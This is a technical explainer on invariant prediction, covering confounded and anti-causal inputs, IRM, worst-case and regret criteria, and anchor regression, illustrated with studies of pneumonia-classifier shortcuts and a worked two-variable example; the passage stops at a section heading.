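# Confounders, anti-causal variables and the limits of invariant prediction: when the invariant predictor is the best one for new environments

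## Background: environments, structural models and invariant prediction

Invariant prediction is an approach in statistics and machine learning for training predictors that must work in settings other than those the training data came from. A predictor is a function that takes inputs, such as the pixels of an X-ray image, and returns an estimate of a label, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers often have data from several settings, such as different hospitals, regions or cameras. Invariant prediction restricts the predictor to relationships between inputs and label that are the same in all these settings, in the hope that they will also hold in new ones.

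This problem is well documented in chest radiographs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on images from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and tested it at a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2% of images) than in the NIH data (1.2%), so the hospital was a strong predictor of the disease. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify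 the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the images from either training hospital, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital cannot help, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the AUC of 0.815 has a wide confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885), and the hospitals also differed in how they labelled images. A controlled experiment in the same study provides better evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When prevalence was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the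 training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

Newer networks have the same problem, sometimes in another form. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. The networks could still largely rank patients correctly, but the cut-off scores chosen at NIH no longer worked. At Stanford, the share of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) that one network flagged fell from 0.424 to 0.008.

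Much of the literature uses a different example, in which a classifier relies on green pasture to recognise cows and therefore fails on cows at the beach. The version with cows and camels is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), although some later papers describe it as an actual experiment. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed a few real photographs of cows by the sea that a commercial image tagger missed or misclassified, but its measurements come from wildlife cameras. An animal classifier had an error rate of 19% at the camera locations in its training data and 41% at new locations.

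### Environments and the goal

An environment is a setting with its own joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and the label $Y$. The risk $R_k(f)$ of a predictor $f$ in environment $k$ is its expected loss there. For numerical labels, the loss is usually the squared error, $(Y - f(X))^2$.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard way to train a model, pools all the training data and chooses the predictor with the smallest average loss. Pooling discards the record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this record would let us distinguish stable associations from unstable ones. In the pneumonia case, using the marks of the hospital lowered the average training loss, so ERM will use them.

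The goal for new environments is usually stated as a worst case:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{k \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_k(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all environments that may occur, including the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. The predictor that attains the minimum is the ideal predictor. We cannot compute it directly, because the data come only from $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. If $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contained every conceivable distribution, the training data would not help with the worst one. The goal therefore makes sense only if we specify what may change between environments and what may not.

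### Structural models and three graphs

A structural model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, which must not contain loops. An intervention creates a new environment by replacing one or more of the equations and leaving the others unchanged. For example, a hospital that buys a different scanner changes the equation for the brightness of the image but not the equation for the disease. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention that preserves the average of $Y$ given its direct causes and keeps the variance of $Y$ around that average within a finite range.

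Three simple graphs cover most of what follows. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, illustrate them with an image of an animal, where $X_1$ is the animal's shape, $X_2$ is the colour of the background and $Y$ is the label. In each graph, $X_1$ causes $Y$ in the same way in every environment. The graphs differ in the position of $X_2$.

Under covariate shift, $X_2$ has no connection with $X_1$ or $Y$. Environments differ in how common each input is, but the average label for a given input is the same everywhere. The term "covariate shift" covers every situation with this last property, whatever the graph. With enough data, ERM gives the background no weight, so it does no harm here.

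An input $X_2$ is confounded when an unobserved variable, called a confounder, influences both $X_2$ and $Y$. The background then helps to predict the label because it carries information about the confounder, although changing the background would not change the label. Zech and colleagues found something similar at Mount Sinai. The inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and among patients X-rayed with them, pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Which patients go to which department plausibly affects both the look of the image and the odds of disease, and another hospital may have assigned its scanners the other way round.

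An anti-causal input $X_2$ is an effect of the label, so the arrow runs from $Y$ to $X_2$. For example, doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the drain is then visible on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found that a pneumothorax classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Zech and colleagues had warned that in an emergency department, where nobody has treated the patient yet, such a classifier may miss the cases that matter.

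A spurious feature is an input whose association with the label can change between environments, either through a confounder or because the input is an effect of the label. For both kinds, the average label given all the inputs varies between environments, while the average label given $X_1$ alone does not.

Which graph applies is not always obvious. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses handwritten digits as its standard case of anti-causal prediction, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. But when annotators label existing photographs, the image produces the label, and Ahuja and colleagues note that such datasets may contain no anti-causal inputs. The analyst therefore needs to know how the labels were produced as well as what the images show.

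### From invariant causal prediction to IRM

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced the idea of using invariance across environments for statistical inference in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Their method, invariant causal prediction, relies on the fact that the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variable other than $Y$. It uses this fact to infer the causes, by testing every subset of the inputs for this stability and accepting only those inputs that appear in all the subsets that pass. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the method assumes that each input is a meaningful causal variable, which a pixel is not. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to avoid both problems by learning a representation of the inputs instead of selecting among them.

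Their predictors have two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the inputs into features, and a readout $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The combination $w \circ \Phi$ is an invariant predictor if $w$ is the best possible readout on $\Phi$ in every training environment at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_k(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } k \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

No hospital could lower its error by refitting the last step, the readout, on its own data. For squared error and an unrestricted readout, this condition holds exactly when patients with the same feature values have the same average label in every environment where those values occur.

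Invariance alone is a weak requirement. A representation that outputs the same constant for every input satisfies it whenever the average label is the same everywhere, and predicts next to nothing. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_k(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_k(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } k \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

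The model can be as accurate as possible, as long as it does not rely on associations whose optimal weights differ between training environments.

This problem is hard to solve as it stands, because each constraint is itself a minimization. In practice Arjovsky and colleagues let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself, fix the readout as multiplication by 1, and replace the constraint with a penalty on a gradient, a version they call IRMv1:

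$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R_k(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_k(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

If multiplying every prediction by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the loss in some environment, then 1 is not the best readout there, and the slope is nonzero. With squared error, the slope is $-2\,\mathbb{E}_k[(Y - \Phi(X))\,\Phi(X)]$, which is zero when the product of error and prediction averages to zero. The penalty has weight $\lambda$, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

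A more obvious penalty would be the distance between $w$ and the best readout in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on a small linear model and found that the penalty jumps at the representation that drops the spurious feature, and shrinks towards zero as that feature's scale in the representation grows without bound. An optimizer would therefore struggle to find the right representation. The gradient penalty is smooth, but it only tests whether rescaling the predictions would improve them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that every fully invariant predictor passes this test, but so do some other predictors, which becomes important for nonlinear models.

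In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-wrote the IRM paper, sums up its principle as "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations" and concedes that the empirical evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. Part of the difficulty is that the invariant predictor has to be the ideal one for the structural model, and the training environments also have to be numerous and different enough to reveal it.

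### A running example

A model with two inputs is enough to examine both. Let $X_1$, $e$ and $n$ be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and let

$$Y = X_1 + e, \qquad X_2 = aY + n$$

Only the number $a$ changes between environments. $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an anti-causal input. For example, $Y$ could be the severity of a disease, $X_1$ an exposure that contributes to it, and $X_2$ the dose of a drug (relative to the average dose) that doctors give in response. Then $a$ describes a hospital's prescribing habit, and it is negative where doctors give sicker patients lower doses. Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar model, in which the amount of noise changes between environments and the coefficient stays fixed.

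A linear predictor has the form $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$. Substituting the two equations into its error gives

$$Y - b_1X_1 - b_2X_2 = (1 - b_1 - ab_2)\,X_1 + (1 - ab_2)\,e - b_2\,n$$

Because the three variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

$$R_a(b_1, b_2) = (1 - b_1 - ab_2)^2 + (1 - ab_2)^2 + b_2^2$$

The term $(1 - b_1 - ab_2)^2$ is the error in accounting for $X_1$, which enters the prediction directly with weight $b_1$ and through $X_2$ with weight $ab_2$. The term $(1 - ab_2)^2$ comes from $e$, the part of the label that $X_1$ does not determine. Only $X_2$ contains information about $e$, which is the only reason to use it. The term $b_2^2$ comes from the noise $n$, which any nonzero weight on $X_2$ adds to the prediction.

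Let $b_1 = b_2 = \tfrac12$. In an environment with $a = 1$, the three terms are $0$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$, so the risk is 0.5. When $a = -1$, they are $1$, $\tfrac94$ and $\tfrac14$, so the risk is 3.5. A predictor that always outputs 0 has a risk of 2 in both environments.

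## Working out the ideal predictor from the structural model

The risk formula of the running example shows how any linear predictor performs in any hospital. In a hospital with coefficient $a$, the best weights are

$$b_1 = \frac{1}{1+a^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a}{1+a^2},$$

and they leave a risk of $1/(1+a^2)$. The more strongly doctors adjust the dose to the severity of the disease, the better the dose predicts it.

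Suppose half the training data come from a hospital with $a = 1$ and half from one with $a = 2$. Setting the derivatives of the average risk to zero gives $b_1 = 1 - 1.5\,b_2$ and $7.5\,b_2 = 3$, so the ERM solution is $(b_1, b_2) = (0.4, 0.4)$. Its risk is 0.56 in the first hospital and 0.24 in the second. In a new hospital with $a = -1$, the risk is 3.12, which is worse than always predicting 0.

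The invariant predictor is $(1, 0)$, because the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ whatever the doctors do. Its risk is 1 for every $a$, which is higher than ERM's risk in both training hospitals and far lower at $a = -1$. The better choice therefore depends on which values of $a$ may occur. (Data from only two hospitals may also allow false invariant predictors, but here we take the structural model as known.)

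### The worst-case theorem

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor is ideal under two assumptions. Let $\Phi^*$ be the representation that extracts the causal features, and let $Z = \Phi^*(X)$.

- **Fixed mean and variance.** In every environment $k$ in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, the label has the same conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}_k[Y \mid Z = z] = m(z)$, and the same conditional variance, $\text{Var}_k[Y \mid Z = z] = \xi^2$.
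- **An uninformative environment.** $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains an environment $q$ in which $Y$ is independent of $X$ given $Z$. In $q$, the other inputs add nothing to the causal features.

Under squared error, the predictor $m \circ \Phi^*$ then has the smallest worst-case risk of all functions of $X$. The proof computes the risk of this predictor and shows that every other function of $X$ has at least as high a risk in $q$.

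In any environment $k$, the risk of $m \circ \Phi^*$ is the average conditional variance of the label:

$$R_k(m \circ \Phi^*) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[(Y - m(Z))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\text{Var}_k[Y \mid Z]\big] = \xi^2$$

Now take any other predictor $f$, which may use all the inputs, and look at its risk in $q$. Adding and subtracting $m(Z)$ inside the square gives

$$R_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(Y - m(Z))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[(m(Z) - f(X))^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[(Y - m(Z))(m(Z) - f(X))\big]$$

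The last term is zero. Once we know $X$, the factor $m(Z) - f(X)$ is a fixed number, and the average of $Y - m(Z)$ given $X$ is zero in $q$, because $X$ tells us nothing about $Y$ there beyond what $Z$ does. The first term is $\xi^2$ and the middle term cannot be negative, so $R_q(f) \ge \xi^2$. It follows that

$$\max_{k} R_k(f) \;\ge\; R_q(f) \;\ge\; \xi^2 \;=\; \max_{k} R_k(m \circ \Phi^*)$$

The fixed mean ensures that $m$ is the same function in every environment, and the fixed variance gives the invariant predictor the same risk in each. The uninformative environment ensures that no predictor can have risk below $\xi^2$ everywhere. Without it, a predictor that uses the other inputs might do so in every environment that can occur.

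The proof also works under weaker assumptions. In $q$, it is enough that the average label given all the inputs equals $m(Z)$. The variance may differ between environments as long as none is noisier than $q$. The environment $q$ only has to be possible and need not be in the training data, so the analyst has to argue from domain knowledge that it could occur.

Earlier work contains related theorems. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves that predicting from an invariant set of inputs is optimal when an adversary chooses the new environment. According to Ahuja and colleagues, the original IRM paper did not include a proof, and a similar result by Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) covers more loss functions but requires the whole conditional distribution of the label to stay fixed.

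### The ideal predictor in the running example

If $a$ can be 0, there may be a hospital where doctors choose the dose without regard to severity, which is the uninformative environment. The risk there is $(1-b_1)^2 + 1 + b_2^2$, which is at least 1 and equals 1 only for $(1, 0)$. The invariant predictor is therefore ideal, and by the theorem no nonlinear function improves on it.

Among linear predictors, $(1, 0)$ is also ideal in some cases where $a$ is never 0. If $a$ can be $-1$ or $1$, the average of the two risks is $1 + (1-b_1)^2 + 3b_2^2$, so at least one of them is 1 or more. A weighted average gives the same result for any pair of a negative and a positive value. A nonlinear predictor can do better in these cases, because a dose far from its average suggests that $Y$ is far from its average too, whatever the sign of $a$, and $X_1$ suggests in which direction. $(1, 0)$ is also the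 ideal linear predictor if $a$ has no upper limit, because the risk contains the term $2a^2b_2^2$, so any nonzero weight on the dose makes the worst-case risk infinite.

The answer changes if $a$ stays between 0.5 and 2, so that doctors everywhere give sicker patients more of the drug, within limits. At $a = 0.5$ the best linear predictor has weights $(0.8, 0.4)$ and a risk of 0.8. Its risk in other hospitals is $1.2 - 0.96a + 0.32a^2$. This is a parabola that opens upwards, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The risk is 0.8 at $a = 0.5$ and 0.56 at $a = 2$, so the worst case is 0.8. No linear predictor can have a lower worst case, because none has a risk below 0.8 at $a = 0.5$, so this is the ideal linear predictor. The invariant predictor has a risk of 1 in every hospital, which is slightly worse than even ERM's worst case of 0.96.

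| Predictor $(b_1, b_2)$ | $a=-1$ | $a=0$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ | $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM $(0.4, 0.4)$ | 3.12 | 1.52 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Invariant $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal for $0.5 \le a \le 2$: $(0.8, 0.4)$ | 2.48 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Best for each $a$ separately | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In both cases, we can look for the ideal predictor by fitting one to the hardest environment, where even the best predictor has a high risk. If the fitted predictor does no worse in any other environment, it is ideal, because no competitor can beat it in the hardest one. When $a$ can be 0, the hardest hospital is the one with $a = 0$, and the predictor fitted to it happens to be the invariant one. When $a$ is at least 0.5, the predictor fitted to the hardest hospital uses the dose.

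The condition that the fit does no worse elsewhere can fail. If $a$ ranges from $l > 0$ to $u$, the fit to $a = l$ is ideal only if $u \le l + 1/l$. For $l = 0.5$ the limit is 2.5, and for $l = 1$ it is 2. If $a$ ranges from 1 to 3, the fit to $a = 1$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its risk at $a = 3$ is 1.5. The ideal linear predictor is instead $(6/11, 4/11)$, which has a risk of $6/11 \approx 0.55$ at both ends of the range. ERM would find this predictor if seven eighths of its data came from $a = 1$ and one eighth from $a = 3$.

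### Hidden variables and misjudged ranges

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, extend these conditions to models with a hidden variable $H$. In their model, $Y = f(X) + \xi_Y$, where the noise $\xi_Y$ has mean zero and depends on $H$, and $H$ also influences $X$. For any intervention $i$ on the inputs, the risk of a predictor $g$ splits into three parts:

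$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(Y - g(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\xi_Y^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\xi_Y\,(f(X) - g(X))\big]$$

A predictor can improve on the causal function $f$ only through the last part, by using the dependence between the inputs and the noise. An intervention that makes the inputs independent of $H$ sets this part to zero. Christiansen and colleagues call such an intervention confounding-removing and prove that $f$ is ideal if the set of possible interventions contains one. With linear predictors, $f$ is also the only ideal predictor if interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

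Their framework also covers some anti-causal inputs, because one can often rewrite an effect of the label as a confounded input. In the running example, substituting for $Y$ gives $X_2 = a(X_1 + e) + n$. The noise $e$ now acts as the hidden variable, since it influences both $Y$ and $X_2$, and setting $a = 0$ is a confounding-removing intervention.

When no such intervention is possible, the ideal predictor can differ from $f$, but only by a limited amount. If the worst-case risk of $g$ is no higher than that of $f$, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most $4\,\text{Var}(\xi_Y)$ in every environment. Each predictor's root-mean-square error is then at most the standard deviation of $\xi_Y$, so the root-mean-square difference between their predictions is at most twice that. In the running example the limit is 4, and the average squared difference between the predictions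 of $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $(1, 0)$ is at most 1.16 over the range from 0.5 to 2.

The ideal predictor for a limited range is therefore reliable only if the range is chosen well. Christiansen and colleagues prove that its worst-case risk is never higher than that of $f$ if the actual interventions are a subset of those assumed, but can be higher if they are not. In the running example, $(0.8, 0.4)$ beats the invariant predictor for any $a$ between about 0.23 and 2.77, so slightly misjudging the range does no harm. At $a = -1$, well outside this interval, its risk is 2.48.

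They also give an example in which the training data do not justify using any predictor other than the causal one. The confounder's influence on $X$ and $Y$ in training does not determine the confounder's scale, and the interventions set $X$ to a multiple of the confounder. Models that match on the training data therefore differ in the new environments, and every predictor other than the causal one does arbitrarily badly under some of these models. Interventions that leave the confounder's contribution to $X$ unchanged, such as adding a constant to $X$, are safer. The causal function is then generally not ideal, but one can work out the ideal predictor, provided the training data determine $f$ wherever new inputs may fall.

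### How ERM errs with confounded and anti-causal inputs

ERM gives weight to a spurious feature whether the feature is confounded or anti-causal. The two cases differ in what happens to the weight on the true cause. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020), in *Linear Regression Games*, work this out for a linear model with causal inputs $X^1$, spurious inputs $X^2$ and a confounder $H$ whose components are independent with variance 1:

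$$Y = \gamma^\top X^1 + \eta_k^\top H + \varepsilon, \qquad X^2 = \alpha_k Y + \Theta_k H + \zeta$$

The weights $\gamma$ are the same in every environment, while those with the index $k$ may change. If $\alpha_k = 0$, the spurious inputs are confounded but not anti-causal, and the best linear predictor in environment $k$ has the weights

$$\Big(\gamma,\ \big(\Theta_k\Theta_k^\top + D_k\big)^{-1}\Theta_k\eta_k\Big)$$

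where $D_k$ is the diagonal matrix of the variances of $\zeta$. The weight on the true causes is exactly right. The proof rests on the fact that $X^2$ depends only on $H$ and $\zeta$, both independent of $X^1$. The two groups of inputs are therefore uncorrelated, and least squares determines their weights separately. This assumes that the confounder does not influence the causes themselves.

A confounded version of the running example keeps $Y = X_1 + e$ and replaces the second equation with $X_2 = ce + n$. The best weights for a single environment are $(1,\ c/(1+c^2))$. Pooling environments with $c = 1$ and $c = 2$ equally gives the weights $(1, 3/7)$, which have risks of 0.51 and 0.20 in those environments and 2.22 at $c = -1$.

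In the anti-causal version, $X_1$ also enters the prediction through the dose, so least squares lowers its direct weight to compensate. In a single hospital, this weight is $b_1 = 1 - ab_2$. This is why pooling $a = 1$ and $a = 2$ gives a weight of only 0.4 on the true cause. In a new hospital with $a = -1$, the dose shifts the prediction in the wrong direction and the direct weight is too small to offset the shift, so the risk is higher, at 3.12.

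The difference matters when repairing a trained model. With a confounded input, we can delete the spurious term and keep the rest, which leaves $(1, 0)$. With an anti-causal input, deleting the term leaves $(0.4, 0)$, which has a risk of 1.36 in every hospital, so the model needs to be refitted on $X_1$ alone.

More data do not help in either case, because the errors remain even when the averages are exact. In a simulation in *Linear Regression Games* with one cause and one effect of the label, ERM learned the weights $(0.34, 0.67)$ instead of the ideal $(1, 0)$. In simulations with ten inputs and 2,000 examples, Ahuja and colleagues found that the squared distance between the ERM weights and the ideal ones was 0.77 for anti-causal inputs and 0.07 for confounded ones. These distances depend on the strength of the randomly drawn influences, and the confounder also acted on the causes, so they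 do not show that confounding is harmless in general.

### Unequal noise and regret

The theorem assumes that the label is equally noisy in every environment. If it is not, the invariant predictor can lose its advantage even when an uninformative environment exists. Suppose one hospital has $a = 0$ and $e$ has variance 1 there, while another has $a = 1$ and $e$ has variance 4. The invariant predictor has a risk of 1 in the first hospital and 4 in the second. The predictor $(1, 0.6)$ has a risk of 1.36 in both. Using the dose lowers the worst-case risk because the dose is informative about $e$ in the hospital where $e$ varies more.

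Noise that no predictor can reduce causes a different problem. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that the environment with the noisiest labels can dominate the worst-case squared error. Suppose the possible hospitals are $a = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, for which the ideal predictor is $(0.8, 0.4)$. If the hospital with $a = 2$ starts to record severity with an independent error of variance 1, every predictor's risk there rises by 1. The worst case is then always at $a = 2$ for predictors close to the optimum, so the ideal predictor becomes $(0.2, 0.4)$, the best fit to that hospital alone. Its risk is 1.2 at $a = 2$. At $a = 0.5$ the risk rises from 0.8 to 1.16, so patients there get worse predictions because of the other hospital's poor records.

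Regret avoids this by comparing each predictor with the best one for the same environment:

$$\text{Regret}_k(f) = R_k(f) - \inf_{g} R_k(g)$$

The recording error adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels. For instance, the predictor $(0.5, 0.4)$ has a regret of 0.09 in both hospitals, with or without the error.

Freni and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest regret over the training environments also minimizes the largest regret over all mixtures of them, as was already known for squared error. If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, the guarantee extends to new environments where the average label given the inputs is a weighted average of those in the training environments. This extension holds for regret even when the noise differs between environments, but it can then fail for squared error. These guarantees don't require an invariant relationship, but they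 don't cover environments outside the span of the training environments. For example, with $a = 1$ and $a = 2$ as training hospitals, the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case risk is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its risk at $a = -1$ is 3.5.

Even when the noise is the same in every environment, the predictor with the smallest worst-case squared error can have a larger worst-case regret than another predictor. When $a$ ranges from 0 to 2, the invariant predictor has the smallest worst-case risk, 1 compared with 1.2 for $(0.8, 0.4)$. But its regret is $a^2/(1+a^2)$, which reaches 0.8 at $a = 2$, while the largest regret of $(0.8, 0.4)$ is 0.36. Someone who minds missing out on available accuracy would not choose the invariant predictor here, so the theorem's result about risk does not extend to regret.

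### Anchor regression: shifts of bounded strength

For one number $a$ and two inputs, we could find the ideal predictor by hand. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, solve the problem for any number of variables, provided that the model is linear and that environments differ by additive shifts of limited size. They use an observed variable $A$, the anchor, which influences the other variables but is not influenced by them. The anchor can be a set of indicators for the hospital. With all variables centred at zero, the model is

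$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} = B \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + MA$$

where $H$ is hidden, $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of $A$, and the matrix $M$ describes how the anchor shifts each variable.

Solving for the variables gives $(I - B)^{-1}(\varepsilon + MA)$. The error of a linear predictor, $Y - b^\top X$, is a linear combination of these variables, so we can write it as $w_b^\top(\varepsilon + MA)$ for some vector $w_b$ that depends on $b$. Since $\varepsilon$ and $A$ are independent, the training risk has two parts:

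$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big] = w_b^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]\,w_b + w_b^\top M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top w_b$$

The first part is the error within environments. The second comes from the shifts between them, and we can measure it by regressing the prediction errors $Y - b^\top X$ on $A$. Let $P_A(Y - b^\top X)$ denote the fitted values of this regression. If $A$ consists of hospital indicators, the fitted values are the average errors in each hospital.

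In a new environment, an unknown shift $v$ replaces $MA$, and the risk becomes $w_b^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]\,w_b + (w_b^\top v)^2$. Suppose that in every direction the squared shift is at most $\gamma$ times its training average, or in matrix terms that $\gamma M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top - vv^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues. Then $(w_b^\top v)^2$ can be at most $\gamma$ times the between-environment part of the training risk, and some permitted shift reaches this value. The worst-case risk is therefore

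$$\sup_{v} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\text{Id} - P_A)(Y - b^\top X)\big)^2\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P_A(Y - b^\top X)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\text{Id}$ leaves its argument unchanged. Everything on the right-hand side is computable from training data, even though $B$, $M$ and $H$ are unknown. Anchor regression chooses the $b$ that minimizes it. One can do this with ordinary least squares, after adding to each variable $\sqrt{\gamma} - 1$ times its own regression on $A$.

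With $\gamma = 1$ the result is ERM, so ERM protects against shifts of the strength seen in training. As $\gamma$ grows, the method increasingly forces the average error to be the same in every environment. In the limit it coincides with instrumental variables regression, a standard method for estimating causal effects. If the anchor influences $Y$ only through $X$ and its shifts are rich enough, this limit gives the causal coefficients.

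A variant of the running example shows the whole path from ERM to invariance. Fix $a = 1$ and let each hospital add its own constant to the dose, so that $X_2 = Y + n + \delta$, with $\delta = 1$ in one training hospital and $\delta = -1$ in the other. Anchor regression gives

$$b_2 = \frac{1}{2 + \gamma}, \qquad b_1 = 1 - b_2, \qquad \text{worst-case risk for } |\delta| \le \sqrt{\gamma}: \ \frac{1 + \gamma}{2 + \gamma}$$

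ERM gives the coefficients $(2/3, 1/3)$, with a worst-case risk of $2/3$ for shifts up to 1. For shifts up to 2, we set $\gamma = 4$ and get $(5/6, 1/6)$, with a worst-case risk of $5/6$. We get $(1, 0)$, with a risk of 1, only when the shifts are unlimited.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues use an example with a single confounded input to show that protecting against arbitrarily large shifts increases the risk under smaller ones. In their example, $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, where $A$ is $-1$ or $1$ and $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and its risk is 5 however far $X$ shifts. ERM has a coefficient of 1.67, with a risk of 3.2 without any shift and 5.4 at a shift of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ has a coefficient of 1.29, with risks of 4.0 and 4.4 in the same two cases. The causal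 coefficient has a lower risk than anchor regression only for shifts larger than about 3.5.

Which variable the shifts act on matters as much as their size. In a second example, the shifts act on the hidden confounder instead of on $X$, and the causal coefficient does worse than both ERM and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ at every strength of shift. A change in the confounder alters the label directly, and the causal coefficient ignores the information that $X$ carries about this change. The worst-case theorem does not apply here because the average label given $X$ is no longer fixed.

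Anchor regression does not improve on ERM in the original running example, where hospitals differ in the coefficient $a$ and every variable has mean zero in every hospital. The average error in each hospital is then zero for any choice of weights, so the penalty is zero and the method returns the ERM solution $(0.4, 0.4)$ for every $\gamma \geq 1$. An analyst who expects the strength of a relationship to change, and not just the level of a variable, needs IRM or a direct worst-case calculation.

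### More than one invariant relationship

Larger structural models may contain several invariant relationships to choose from. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) divides the inputs into mutable ones, whose equations change between environments, and stable ones, whose equations do not. A candidate predictor is the average of $Y$ given some of the stable inputs, calculated as if someone had set the mutable inputs from outside. The candidate that uses all the stable inputs discards the least information, and the paper proves that it has the smallest worst-case risk of all the candidates if $Y$ has no direct arrow to any variable downstream of its mutable effects. The paper also proves that when $Y$ has such an arrow, a candidate that uses fewer stable inputs can have a smaller worst-case risk.

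Suppose, for example, that 80% of the patients referred to a clinic have a disease. A test is positive for 75% of the sick patients who have not taken a drug, and for nobody else. The disease affects who takes the drug, and this effect differs between hospitals. Taking the drug is therefore a mutable effect of the disease, and the test result is a stable variable that depends on both.

In a hospital where a coin toss decides who takes the drug, the best predictor gives a probability of illness of 1 after a positive test. After a negative test, it gives 0.5 without the drug and 0.8 with it. Its squared error is 0.13 there, but 0.178 in a hospital where exactly the healthy patients take the drug. Always predicting 0.8 has an error of 0.16 in every environment. The predictor that uses the test is the best one for the coin-toss hospital, but its error is higher in the other hospital, so the argument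 from the hardest environment does not apply to it.

For such graphs, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk of each candidate directly. They train a neural network to find the most damaging way the mutable inputs could depend on their causes, then choose the candidate with the lowest estimated worst-case risk. They prove that this search finds the true worst case if the mutable inputs can be identified from the training environments and the network finds the maximum risk. In data on Alzheimer's disease, the estimated worst-case risks ranked the candidates in the same order as their largest errors across patient groups, but validation loss did not.

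### Using unlabelled inputs from the new environment

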